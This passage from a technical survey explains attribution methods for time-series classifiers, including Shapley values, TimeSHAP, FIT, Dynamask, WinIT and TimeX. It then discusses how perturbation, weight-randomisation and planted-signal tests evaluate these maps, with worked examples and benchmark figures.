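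The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the change without leaving anything over. Let $N$ be the set of all $m$ parts of the series, and let $v(A)$ be the class score when only the parts in $A$ keep their recorded values and the filler replaces the rest. The value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(m-|A|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\big]$$

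The value for part $i$ is how much the score rises on average when that part is restored, taken over all possible orders of restoring the parts to a series that starts as pure filler. The fraction is the share of these orders in which exactly the parts in $A$ return before $i$. The values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the score of the original series minus the score of pure filler.

If either pulse is enough, the first one restored raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing. Each pulse comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half. If both pulses are necessary, only the second one restored raises the score, so each value is again one half. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Occlusion can, because it gives each pulse 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it is worth computing both measures.

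An exact calculation for $m$ parts needs $2^m$ runs, which is about a million for 20 parts and more than $10^{60}$ for 200 separate time steps. Instead, Shapley sampling draws a limited number of random orders. Each order takes $m + 1$ runs, so 100 orders of 20 parts take 2,100. The values still add up exactly, but each contains random error, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. In one artificial example, Menadjiev and colleagues found that 128 orders gave almost the same ranking of the parts as their largest sample, with a correlation of 0.98.

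### LIME and SHAP on segments

LIME and KernelSHAP hide random combinations of segments and fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if segment $i$ keeps its values and 0 if the filler replaces it. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the segment's relevance. Both methods weight the errors of the fit. LIME gives more weight to combinations that are close to the original series. KernelSHAP uses

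$$\pi(z) = \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|z|}\,|z|\,(m-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of segments kept. With these weights, and with the model forced to match the full series and the pure filler, the coefficients are the Shapley values. In practice the program samples combinations, so they are only approximate.

The weights matter when evidence is redundant. In the example where either pulse is enough, suppose LIME gives a weight of 1 to the original, 0.5 to each version with one pulse hidden, and 0.25 to the version with both hidden. Each pulse then gets a relevance of 0.33, whereas equal weights would give 0.5. As the last weight shrinks towards zero, so does the relevance, and LIME's result approaches that of occlusion.

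How the series is cut also affects the result. The timeXplain framework uses slices of nearly equal length, assuming that neighbouring samples have a similar influence. In an example from Mujkanovic where this assumption fails, two short rising slopes determine the output, but a map made with a few long slices marks much more of the signal, and readers can't detect the error from the map. Very short slices cause a different error, because the program must estimate many coefficients from a small fraction of the possible combinations. As a compromise, Mujkanovic used slices of about five time steps and 10,000 runs per explanation. At that length, a series of 200 steps has 40 slices, which can be hidden in about a trillion combinations.

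With these settings, Mujkanovic compared seven classifiers on 114 UCR datasets. The maps of a residual network had median correlations of 2 to 13 per cent with those of the other classifiers, while the most similar pair reached 53 per cent. Mujkanovic concludes that the residual network relies on different parts of the signal. This may be right, but noise in the maps would also lower the correlations.

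Other segment methods include WindowSHAP, which applies Shapley values to fixed or adaptive windows, and two versions of LIME for time series, TS-MULE and LIMESegment. Menadjiev and colleagues show how sensitive such methods can be to where the segments begin and end. They measured how well the segments' scores predicted the response of an InceptionTime network when each segment was replaced. On a set of heart recordings, the correlation was 0.34 with an automatic segmenter. Moving its boundaries to nearby clean cut points raised this to 0.73 without retraining. On another set of heartbeats, cutting at the waves that cardiologists had marked gave 0.83, against 0.50 for automatic cuts. The correlations cover different segments, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the differences are large.

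### TimeSHAP

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent models with long histories. The paper tests the method on a GRU trained to detect stolen bank accounts from a customer's logins, payments and changes of settings. Each event is a time step and each recorded detail is a channel. The method replaces hidden values with the channel's average in the training data. Replacing all channels of one event scores that event, and replacing one channel throughout the sequence scores that channel.

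The median sequence had about 139 events, far too many for exact Shapley values. TimeSHAP therefore first groups old events:

1. It separates the latest event from all earlier ones and treats the two groups as two parts.
2. It runs the model on the four possible combinations and computes the exact Shapley value of the older group:

$$\phi_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{old}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{all}) - v(\text{new})\big]$$

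3. If the size of this value is below a threshold, 0.025 in the main experiments, it keeps the older events together as a single part. Otherwise it moves the boundary back by one event and repeats the calculation.
4. It runs KernelSHAP on the recent events and the single older part.

TimeSHAP's rule for merging old events cut the median number of parts to 14. With a limit of 32,000 combinations, exact values became possible for 58 per cent of sequences, up from 10 per cent. The relative standard deviation between repeated runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98, so the spread was still about as large as the average value. But the rule can merge events too early. If one old event adds 0.2 and another subtracts 0.2, their total is zero and TimeSHAP merges them, although both matter.

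To score single cells (one channel at one event), TimeSHAP separates only the cells where an important event meets an important channel and groups the rest. If a sequence of 60 events and 10 channels has two important events and three important channels, this leaves 13 groups to score instead of 600 cells.

Bento and colleagues found that the latest event contributed 41 per cent of the score on average and the earlier ones 59 per cent. In one sequence of 286 events, the latest payment contributed almost nothing (0.001). A change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48, and fraud analysts recognised the login and payment that followed as a typical theft. The customer's age also had a high score, and a later audit independently supported this part of the explanation by finding more false alarms for older customers.

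### FIT

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, explain models that update their prediction at every time step, such as a patient's risk of death. Their method, FIT, scores a new observation by how much of the change in the prediction it can account for alone:

$$I(d,t) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y|X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y|X_{0:t-1})\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y|X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y|X_{0:t-1}, x_{d,t})\big)$$

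Here $X_{0:t}$ is the series up to time $t$, $x_{d,t}$ is the new value in channel $d$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum P \ln(P/Q)$ measures how far the probabilities $Q$ are from $P$. The first term is the whole change since the last step. The second is the part left unexplained when only channel $d$ is updated.

Suppose new readings raise a patient's predicted risk from 0.2 to 0.8. If the heart rate alone raises the prediction to 0.8, the heart rate scores 0.83, the maximum in this example. It scores 0.64 if it raises the prediction only to 0.5, and 0 if it leaves the prediction at 0.2. A reading that alone would lower the prediction to 0.1 scores −0.53.

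FIT can't leave out the other new readings, so it trains a second recurrent network to generate plausible values for them from past readings and the one known new reading. It runs the classifier on many such samples and averages the predictions.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on recurrent networks. On an artificial task in which a spike in one channel immediately changes the label, FIT's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.866. Augmented feature occlusion, a plain occlusion method that fills in real values of the same channel, reached 0.932. On a harder task with changing hidden states, FIT scored 0.171 and the next best method 0.041. But the answer key for that task favours methods that look for changes, because it marks only the moments when the state changes, although the label depends on a channel's current value at every step.

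FIT's results on the intensive-care records of MIMIC-III were mixed. For predictions of death, replacing the 50 observations that FIT ranked highest lowered the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect predictions) by 0.133, compared with 0.095 for ordinary occlusion. For predictions of treatment, the drop was 0.050 for FIT and 0.072 for a gradient-based version of SHAP.

FIT is harder to apply to a classifier that gives one label to a complete series. You can feed it the first 10 samples, then the first 11, and so on, but it may not have been trained on partial series, so the changes in its output may not reliably show which samples matter.

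### Dynamask

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, search for the samples that are enough to preserve the prediction. Dynamask gives each sample a number $m_{t,d}$ between 0 and 1, which becomes its relevance, and adjusts all these numbers together by gradient descent. The classifier itself doesn't change. A value of 1 leaves the sample as it is, and lower values move it towards the average of its neighbours:

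$$\tilde{x}_{t,d} = m_{t,d}\, x_{t,d} + (1 - m_{t,d})\, \mu_{t,d}, \qquad \mu_{t,d} = \frac{1}{2W+1} \sum_{s=t-W}^{t+W} x_{s,d}$$

For a spike of height 3 between zeros, with $W = 1$, the average of the spike and its two neighbors is 1. A mask value of 0.5 lowers the spike to 2, and a value of 0 lowers it to 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar also describe a blur whose width grows as the mask value falls, and an average of past samples only.

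The search balances three aims. The prediction for the altered series should stay close to the original one, the mask should not jump abruptly from one time step to the next, and it should select a chosen fraction $a$ of the samples. The term for the last aim is

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \big\lVert \mathrm{sort}(M) - r_a \big\rVert^2$$

where $r_a$ is a list of zeros followed by ones, with ones making up the fraction $a$. If the four mask values are 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.9 and $a$ is a quarter, the target is 0, 0, 0, 1 and the penalty is 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. The term pushes values towards 0 or 1, which makes the map easier to read. Users can raise $a$ step by step to see which samples appear next.

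Dynamask looks for evidence sufficient to preserve the prediction, so it can leave out other evidence that the classifier uses. If two engine pulses are interchangeable and $a$ is small, a mask that keeps either pulse preserves the prediction, so the choice between them may be random. Replacing samples with averages of their neighbours can also miss evidence. In the middle of a long flat stretch, the average equals the recorded value, so hiding those samples changes nothing, even for the classifier that recognises a stalled machine by its flat signal.

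In later studies, Dynamask was competitive on some artificial tasks when applied to a GRU. Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues tested it on transformers in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*. On a task with known patterns, it scored 0.22, while integrated gradients scored 0.75.

### Delayed effects and learned replacements

FIT misses evidence that takes effect later. When a spike arrives but the prediction changes only some steps afterwards, FIT sees no change at the spike, and at the later step the new sample is an ordinary one. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, address this with WinIT. To score channel $d$ at step $a$ for a later prediction at step $b$, WinIT subtracts two occlusions:

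$$I(d,a,b) = \Delta_{a:b} - \Delta_{a+1:b}$$

WinIT measures the change in the prediction, $\Delta_{a:b}$, when a generator replaces the channel from step $a$ to step $b$. It hides the samples after step $a$ as well because they could reveal the value at $a$. The score for step $a$ is $\Delta_{a:b} - \Delta_{a+1:b}$. If hiding steps 40 to 45 changes the prediction by 0.6 and hiding steps 41 to 45 changes it by 0.1, step 40 scores 0.5. WinIT averages these scores over a window of later predictions. The table shows areas under the precision-recall curve for a one-layer GRU.

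| Method | Immediate spike | Delayed spike | Changing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 |
| Augmented feature occlusion | 0.944 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.022 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 |

WinIT accounts for delayed effects, but if either of two pulses in one channel is enough for the classification and the window reaches back to both, it gives all the credit to the earlier pulse. Hiding everything from the second pulse onwards leaves the first in place, so the prediction changes only when the hidden part includes the first pulse too.

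Extrmask learns the filler as well as the mask. ContraLSP trains the filler by contrastive learning, which compares series with one another, and adds gates that keep the mask sparse. TimeX trains a copy of the classifier to substitute for it on incomplete series. Another network gives each sample a probability of being kept, and TimeX draws a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities. The copy learns to match the original's predictions and to place two series close together in its internal representation if the original does.

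TimeX uses all-or-nothing masks because partial masks can leave a pattern intact. For example, mask values of 0.5 and 0.9 turn samples of 10 and 2 into 5 and 1.8, so the first is still the peak despite its lower relevance. For transformers that classify heartbeats, TimeX reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.47, compared with 0.42 for integrated gradients and 0.33 for Dynamask. Queen and colleagues report that TimeX also led on LSTMs and convolutional networks. However, its map describes a copy of the classifier, which may have learned to use different evidence from the original. TimeX++ builds on TimeX with an objective from information theory and tries to keep the altered series close to real ones.

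Jang and colleagues retested these methods in 2025 on a GRU that predicts deaths in MIMIC-III. They measured cumulative prediction difference (CPD) for the 50 highest-ranked samples, where higher is better, and the share of predictions that stayed the same after they removed the top 20 per cent at once, where lower is better.

| Method | CPD | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.015 | 99.1% |
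| WinIT | 0.020 | 98.9% |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 97.4% |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 92.1% |
| TimeX | 0.064 | 97.4% |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | 98.7% |
| Augmented feature occlusion | 0.120 | 97.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 97.4% |

ContraLSP is the best in one column and the worst in the other. Jang and colleagues say such reversals happen because learned masks give no relevance to evidence against the predicted class. Plain occlusion with real values has a higher CPD than all six methods designed for time series. But these tests removed samples by setting them to zero. WinIT and TimeX did much better in the later test by Kim and colleagues, which carried the last value forward instead.

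### When the filler causes the drop

A classifier is trained on real series, so training does not determine its output for a series with a stretch of zeros in the middle. The drop in the class score when that stretch is hidden therefore combines the effect of losing information with the effect of giving the network an unfamiliar input.

Suppose a healthy engine gives a steady reading of 3, and a network uses the filter −1, 2, −1 to detect faults from sudden jumps. Replacing one sample in the middle with zero produces two new responses of 3, one on each side of the gap. Because the network is reacting to the edges of the gap, the score for "faulty" rises wherever the gap lies, and every part of the recording seems essential to the label "healthy".

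Menadjiev and colleagues' comparison shows how much the filler can affect a method's test results. On artificial series, TimeSHAP's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with an InceptionTime network's response when an artificial filler replaced each part, but −0.30 when a generator created a realistic replacement. The team's own method, which uses such a generator, had correlations of −0.18 and 0.87 in the same two tests. Each method did well when the test hid evidence the way the method does. On heartbeats the two tests disagreed less, and both methods had positive correlations in both.

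Realistic fillers reduce the problem if the generator is good. Menadjiev and colleagues found that theirs misjudged the range of plausible values, even on datasets where its maps scored best. Another remedy, which must be applied before the model goes into use, is to hide random stretches during training so that the training data includes the filler. Sometimes the ordinary training data already contains the filler, for example if a sensor reports zeros whenever its connection fails. Zeros are then a realistic choice, although the classifier may have learned to treat a failed connection as evidence in itself.

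For a classifier already in use, a simple check is to repeat the occlusion with several fillers and to hide windows of the same length elsewhere in the series. If the score falls by about the same amount wherever the hidden window is, the filler is a likely cause of the drop.

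## How can one test whether a map is right?

No one knows the correct map for a real recording, so researchers test maps indirectly. They scramble the network's weights and see whether the map changes, plant a known signal in artificial data and see whether the map highlights it, or alter the highest-scored samples and see whether the prediction falls. Each test relies on an assumption that can be wrong, and different tests often give conflicting results for the same maps.

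### Scrambling the weights

If a map stays the same after random numbers replace the network's weights, it can't be describing what the network learned, because the weights hold everything it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and after each step measured how closely the new map matched the original. They also trained the same type of network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its examples, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

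Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers were randomized. This method works like the plain gradient but sets negative gradients to zero at every rectifier during the backward pass. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. The series 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 shows why. Gradient times input is zero everywhere except at step 3, whatever the weights are. Random weights can change the size and sign of that one score but not its position, so ranking the steps by absolute score would give the same order before and after randomization. A heartbeat that stays near zero apart from one tall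 spike is close to this case.

The outcome therefore depends on the data as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested this with pictures that each contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps marked that object and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. A recording with a single conspicuous event is a poor choice for this test because the maps of a trained and a random network may both mark the event.

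The results for time series are similar to those for photographs. In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) applied twelve methods to a one-dimensional version of AlexNet, an early image network. When they randomised the upper layers, the rank correlation with the original map dropped by 0.5 or more for every method except guided backpropagation, whose maps changed only once the lower layers were random. When they trained the network on shuffled labels, the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.2. But on a dataset in which one abnormal point can decide the label, integrated gradients still marked the abnormal peak after training on shuffled labels. The method multiplies gradients by each value's distance from zero, which may have been enough to make the peak stand out.

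### Planting a known signal

In artificial data, the experimenter decides where the information about the class lies. *AnchorMoE* (2026) uses a typical design in which each series has 128 time steps and four channels of random noise. Each of the three classes has one or two 16-step patterns, such as a sine or square wave, in channels that depend on the class. After training, the map should rank the steps inside the patterns above all the others. The test covers only series that the network classified correctly, because the network is more likely to have used the patterns in those. The ten datasets of the 2020 benchmark mentioned earlier follow the same principle. *xaitimesynth* (2026) is software for building such tests.

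*AnchorMoE* uses four versions of the data, which differ in what competes with the true evidence. This matters because, if the pattern is the only thing that rises above the noise, a map that marks the tallest stretch will score well even if it ignores the network.

The test assumes that the network uses the whole planted signal and nothing else. Suppose the signal is a plateau of 60 steps in a series of 150, and the network recognises it by its edges alone. A correct map might then rank the three steps at each edge highest and everything else at random. Although the map is correct, its area under the precision-recall curve would be about 0.51, not much better than the 0.40 of a completely random ranking.

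### Altering the highest-scored samples

Real recordings come without an answer key, so most studies of them use perturbation. They replace the samples in order of their scores and track the probability of the original label. The degradation score compares two orders, one starting with the most relevant samples and one starting with the least relevant:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(q_i^{\text{least}} - q_i^{\text{most}}\right)$$

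Here $q_i^{\text{most}}$ is the probability after replacing the $i$ highest-scored time steps, $q_i^{\text{least}}$ is the probability after replacing the $i$ lowest-scored ones, and $m$ is the number of replacements. Suppose three replacements lower the probability to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20 when the highest-scored steps go first, and to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 when the lowest-scored go first. The differences are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.65, and the degradation score is their mean, 0.53. The maximum score is 1. A score of 0 means the order makes no difference, and a negative score means replacing the lowest-scored time steps first lowered the probability more.

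Comparing both orders guards against replacement values that change the prediction wherever they are placed. In the earlier example of a healthy engine with a steady reading, a gap of zeros anywhere makes the network report a fault. Both probabilities then fall together, so the degradation score stays near zero. If the test replaced only the highest-scored samples, the fall would look like evidence that the map is right.

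Checking that the scores add up to the change in output cannot replace altering the input, because methods that satisfy completeness pass that check trivially (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

### Retraining on the altered data

The main objection to perturbation is that the altered series lie outside the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect in photographs by replacing a randomly chosen 90 per cent of the pixels. A residual network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent on the originals to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53 per cent. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

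ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", computes a map for every training and test example and replaces the highest-scored share of the input with the mean. It then trains five new networks from scratch on the altered data and averages their accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better map.

Hooker and colleagues showed the advantage of retraining on an artificial task with 16 input variables, only four of them informative. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put all twelve useless variables first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all twelve, 75 per cent of the variables, had been removed. In ROAR tests on photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking at identifying the informative pixels.

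That verdict may be unfair, because the retrained network is not the one that the maps explain. For the LSTM that recognises a faulty engine by the second of two pulses, a correct map marks the second pulse, and ROAR erases it from every recording. The new network learns to use the first pulse instead and is just as accurate, so the correct map appears worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes and that redundant inputs are a problem. They suggest removing more and more of the input and watching for a sudden fall in accuracy, which would happen here once both pulses were gone. This shows that the data are redundant, but not which pulse the original network used.

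The position of the blanks can also reveal the label. If the maps mark an early stretch for one class and a late stretch for another, a new network can classify the altered series from that position alone.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify a third distortion. ROAR removes the samples with the highest positive scores but leaves those with strongly negative scores, which often carry much information about the class, and the retrained network learns from them. When they ranked integrated gradients by absolute size in an image example, removing the top 90 per cent lowered accuracy by 6 per cent more than random removal did.

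One alternative to ROAR keeps the highest-scored inputs instead of removing them, and briefly fine-tunes the explained network instead of training a new one. The strictest version adjusts only the final classification layers, so the features the network has learned stay unchanged. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this takes about a hundredth of the computation of full retraining. The fine-tuned network is closer to the original than a network retrained for ROAR, but the method tests whether the kept inputs are enough for a good prediction, not whether the original network used them.

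Turbé and colleagues avoid retraining by including randomly perturbed series in the original training data, the remedy mentioned earlier for occlusion. How much these corrections matter depends on the data. *F-Fidelity* (2024) reports that for LSTMs on the Boiler dataset of valve faults, neither plain perturbation nor ROAR could distinguish better explanations from worse ones. But on two text datasets, plain perturbation gave almost the same results as the corrected measures.

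### A test that works for one class

A degradation score that looks good on average may reflect only some of the classes. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) computed the score for five methods on four UCR datasets, using a residual network and InceptionTime. They replaced samples in steps of 2 per cent of the series, up to half, and used up to 300 test series per class.

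On FordB with InceptionTime, the scores for integrated gradients and occlusion clustered around zero for one class and were clearly positive for the other. Baer and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for differences between the classes:

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \alpha\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_i - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_j\right|$$

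$\overline{\mathrm{DS}}$ is the mean over all series, $\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_i$ is the mean for class $i$, $C$ is the number of classes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They use $\alpha = 1$. With two equally large classes, $\Delta$ is half the gap between the class means, so the adjusted score is the mean for the worse class. The table gives results for occlusion maps made by replacing values with zeros.

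| Dataset | Residual network, mean | Residual network, adjusted | InceptionTime, mean | InceptionTime, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.138 | 0.013 | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.271 | 0.226 | 0.269 | 0.162 |

For FordA with InceptionTime, the mean works out from the two figures to about 0.41 for one class and zero for the other. ElectricDevices loses less, but it has seven classes, and averaging over all pairs of classes can hide a large gap in one pair.

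Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate certain replacement values with certain classes. If a network associates a stretch of zeros with class 0, inserting zeros into a class 0 series pushes the prediction toward class 0, whichever samples they replace. The results for other replacement values fit this explanation. On Wafer with InceptionTime, the same occlusion maps scored 0.278 with zeros and −0.204 with random noise. Gradient SHAP scored only 0.050 with zeros but was the best of the five methods with noise, at 0.177. A study that used only one kind of replacement could therefore have ranked occlusion either above or below Gradient SHAP.

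In some tasks the reason may be simpler. A recording may be labelled as a healthy engine only because nothing in it indicates a fault. Removing samples then removes no evidence, so the label stays the same in both orders and the degradation score is zero for any map. A low score for one class can therefore mean a bad map, an unsuitable filler or a class defined by the absence of a signal. The penalty shows that there is a problem, but not which of these caused it. Baer and colleagues recommend using the penalty, reporting each class separately and trying several fillers that push the prediction towards different classes.

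### When the tests contradict each other

To find out whether the maps or the test caused the differences, the same group built eight datasets with known signals for *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025). Each series has 150 time steps and contains a plateau, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend at a random position in noise. In four datasets, the signal lasts 60 steps in both classes and is twice as high in class 1 as in class 0. In the other four, the signal has the same height in both classes but lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

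Baer and colleagues applied plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion to a residual network and InceptionTime, which were at least 90 per cent accurate with one exception. They then scored each map in two ways: by the degradation score, with zeros or noise as the filler, and by how well it located the signal. A random ranking has an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the share $P$ of time steps that contain the signal, so they corrected for it:

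$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - P}{1 - P}$$

An uncorrected area of 0.70 becomes 0.63 for a signal of 30 steps and 0.50 for one of 60.

When scored on how well they located the signal, the maps were better for class 1, which had the stronger or longer signal, in seven of the eight datasets. For example, InceptionTime classified strong and weak sine waves without error, but the corrected score of its occlusion maps was 0.68 for the strong waves and 0.22 for the weak ones. By the degradation score, the maps were better for class 0 in six of the eight datasets. Within each dataset and class, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. For sine waves of different heights, it was −0.18 in class 0 and 0.112 in class 1. A map that located the signal well was therefore hardly more likely to score well when the experimenters altered the samples it marked.

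Baer and colleagues conclude that one test measures whether a map covers the planted signal, while the other measures how sensitive the network is to the marked samples. They suggest that a network may use only sparse markers, such as the edges of a plateau, so a map that marks those edges would cover little of the signal.

The design suggests a further reason. Both classes contain the signal and differ only in its height or length. Once the replacements erase the signal, the series belongs to neither class, and training doesn't determine which label the network will give it. If the network labels such a series class 1, erasing the signal changes the label of class 0 series but not of class 1 series. The degradation score would then favour class 0 even if every map were perfect. The number of replacements may also matter, because it equals the length of the signal, which is twice as great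 for class 1 in half of the datasets.

The disagreement doesn't show which test is wrong. Neither directly measures what the network uses. The study also covers only simple, single-channel series with one signal each.

### What an average hides

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, tested nine methods on two convolutional networks and six classification datasets, and added a task in which networks label every time step. They measured six qualities of a map: whether it depends on the network's weights, passes the perturbation test, differs between classes, changes little under small amounts of noise, looks similar for series of the same class, and falls within the labelled stretch. The six measures hardly correlated. No method did well on all six, and none worked reliably on a bidirectional LSTM.

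Results differed even within the perturbation test. Löffler and colleagues replaced the highest-scored samples wherever they lay in one version, and one connected stretch around the highest score in the other. Grad-CAM did best in the first version but comparatively poorly in the second. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised scores in the first version, while penalising large weights tended to raise them in the second. On FordA, these networks differed by only about 1 per cent in accuracy. A perturbation score thus depends on how widely the network's evidence is spread, as well as on the quality of the map.

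An average over many recordings can also hide failures on individual ones. A doctor reading a map of one patient's heartbeat gains little from knowing that the method works on most patients. In *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) tested DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines. Altering the 15 per cent of samples that DeepSHAP scored highest lowered the network's score by an average of 0.66, on a scale where 1 is a complete loss. Yet the network's score hardly changed for two of the four series they show. The highest-scored samples were scattered throughout those two series, but clustered on the decisive wave in the other two.

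Wei and colleagues therefore look at the whole distribution of drops. They measure its skewness, which shows whether most drops are large with a few small exceptions, and its kurtosis, which shows how tightly the drops cluster. A tight cluster is good only if the drops in it are large. In one experiment, KernelSHAP had a high kurtosis because nearly all its drops were close to zero, so one still has to check the average drop first.

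In a test of six methods on 20 public datasets, DeepSHAP had the best and most consistent scores for convolutional networks, Shapley sampling did best for bidirectional LSTMs and transformers, and KernelSHAP had the lowest average scores throughout. However, a small drop in the predicted probability doesn't always mean the map is bad. If the network is very sure of its label, altering even the right samples may barely change the probability, just as removing one of two engine pulses lowered it by only 0.05. Calibrating one network's confidence during training made the drops more consistent but did not change the ranking of the methods.

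### How far do methods disagree?

Disagreement between methods casts doubt on a map only if the methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and alter the input in the same way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports considerable disagreement, with median rank correlations below 0.5 between common methods. Wei and colleagues call such disagreement a critical problem and argue that all methods should give the same map for the same network and recording. That standard is too strict, because methods can define a sample's contribution differently. For two interchangeable pulses, for example, occlusion gives different scores from Shapley values, and both are correct.

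Some of the disagreement between methods is noise. In the comparison by Mercier and colleagues, the maps of KernelSHAP and Dynamask resembled those of no other method. KernelSHAP draws random combinations of samples, and slight changes to the input changed its maps by 0.22 to 1.09 on their measure, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for occlusion. Running a randomized method twice on the same recording shows how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

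Mercier and colleagues also restored samples to an all-zero series in order of importance, until 90 per cent of the predictions matched those for the complete series. On ECG5000, a set of heartbeats, guided backpropagation needed 13 per cent of the samples, integrated gradients 11 per cent and occlusion 9 per cent. On FaceDetection, a set of brain recordings, guided backpropagation needed 2 per cent, integrated gradients 63 per cent and occlusion 16 per cent. Guided backpropagation thus needed by far the fewest samples on FaceDetection, although it had fared worst when they scrambled the weights. The network's F1 score on this dataset was only 0.60, so the samples that restored its predictions were not necessarily good evidence for the correct class.

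### Wrong maps that pass

A map of random numbers passes the weight test because it changes each time it is generated. Löffler and colleagues confirmed this, and their random maps also scored a fairly high 0.57 on the perturbation test for one network on FordB. Scrambling the weights can reveal that a method doesn't use the network, but a pass shows at most that the map depends on the weights in some way. Every comparison should include a random map as a baseline for the scores.

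A method that passes a test on planted signals can find a certain kind of evidence when a network relies on it. This is the only one of the three tests with known correct answers, but they are for an artificial task. A method that finds a tall pulse in noise may still miss other kinds of evidence in a real recording. For example, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero misses a flat stretch at zero.

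Perturbation tests a map on the network and recording that the user cares about. Passing shows that replacing the marked samples with a particular filler changes the output more than replacing the others. It doesn't show that the unmarked samples are unimportant, since they may contain the same evidence, or that the network used the marked samples as evidence in the original recording. Cai and colleagues cite work that searched directly for the order of replacements that changes the prediction most. Such an order would score very well on the test, but for the healthy engine with its steady reading, it would only show where a gap of zeros looks most like a fault.

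## Do maps work equally well for convolutional and recurrent classifiers?

In the two largest comparisons, from 2020 and 2022, maps of recurrent networks mostly did worse than maps of convolutional ones. A comparison from 2025 found no such pattern. The question is hard to settle because a test score depends on the network as well as on the map. A high score is easier to get on a network that relies on a few time steps than on one that relies on many.

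### Seventy datasets with known answers

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) is by the group that had described vanishing saliency a year earlier. It extends their tests, which place blocks of signal in noise, to four networks: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a Transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN). A TCN's filters use only current and earlier samples, and these are spaced further apart in deeper layers, so a few layers cover a long stretch. The paper compares ten saliency methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, two SHAP methods (one using gradients, the other DeepLIFT), three kinds of occlusion, and Shapley sampling.

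Each recording has 50 time steps and 50 channels. In most designs, the signal is again a shift of 1, upwards in one class and downwards in the other. The informative block covers more than 35 per cent of the samples in the normal "Middle Box" design and less than 10 per cent in the small version. "Rare Time" puts the signal in most channels for a few steps, and "Rare Feature" puts it in a few channels for most steps. In other designs, the block moves from recording to recording, or its position determines the class. Combining the ten designs with seven kinds of background, from plain noise to periodic and autoregressive series, gives 70 datasets.

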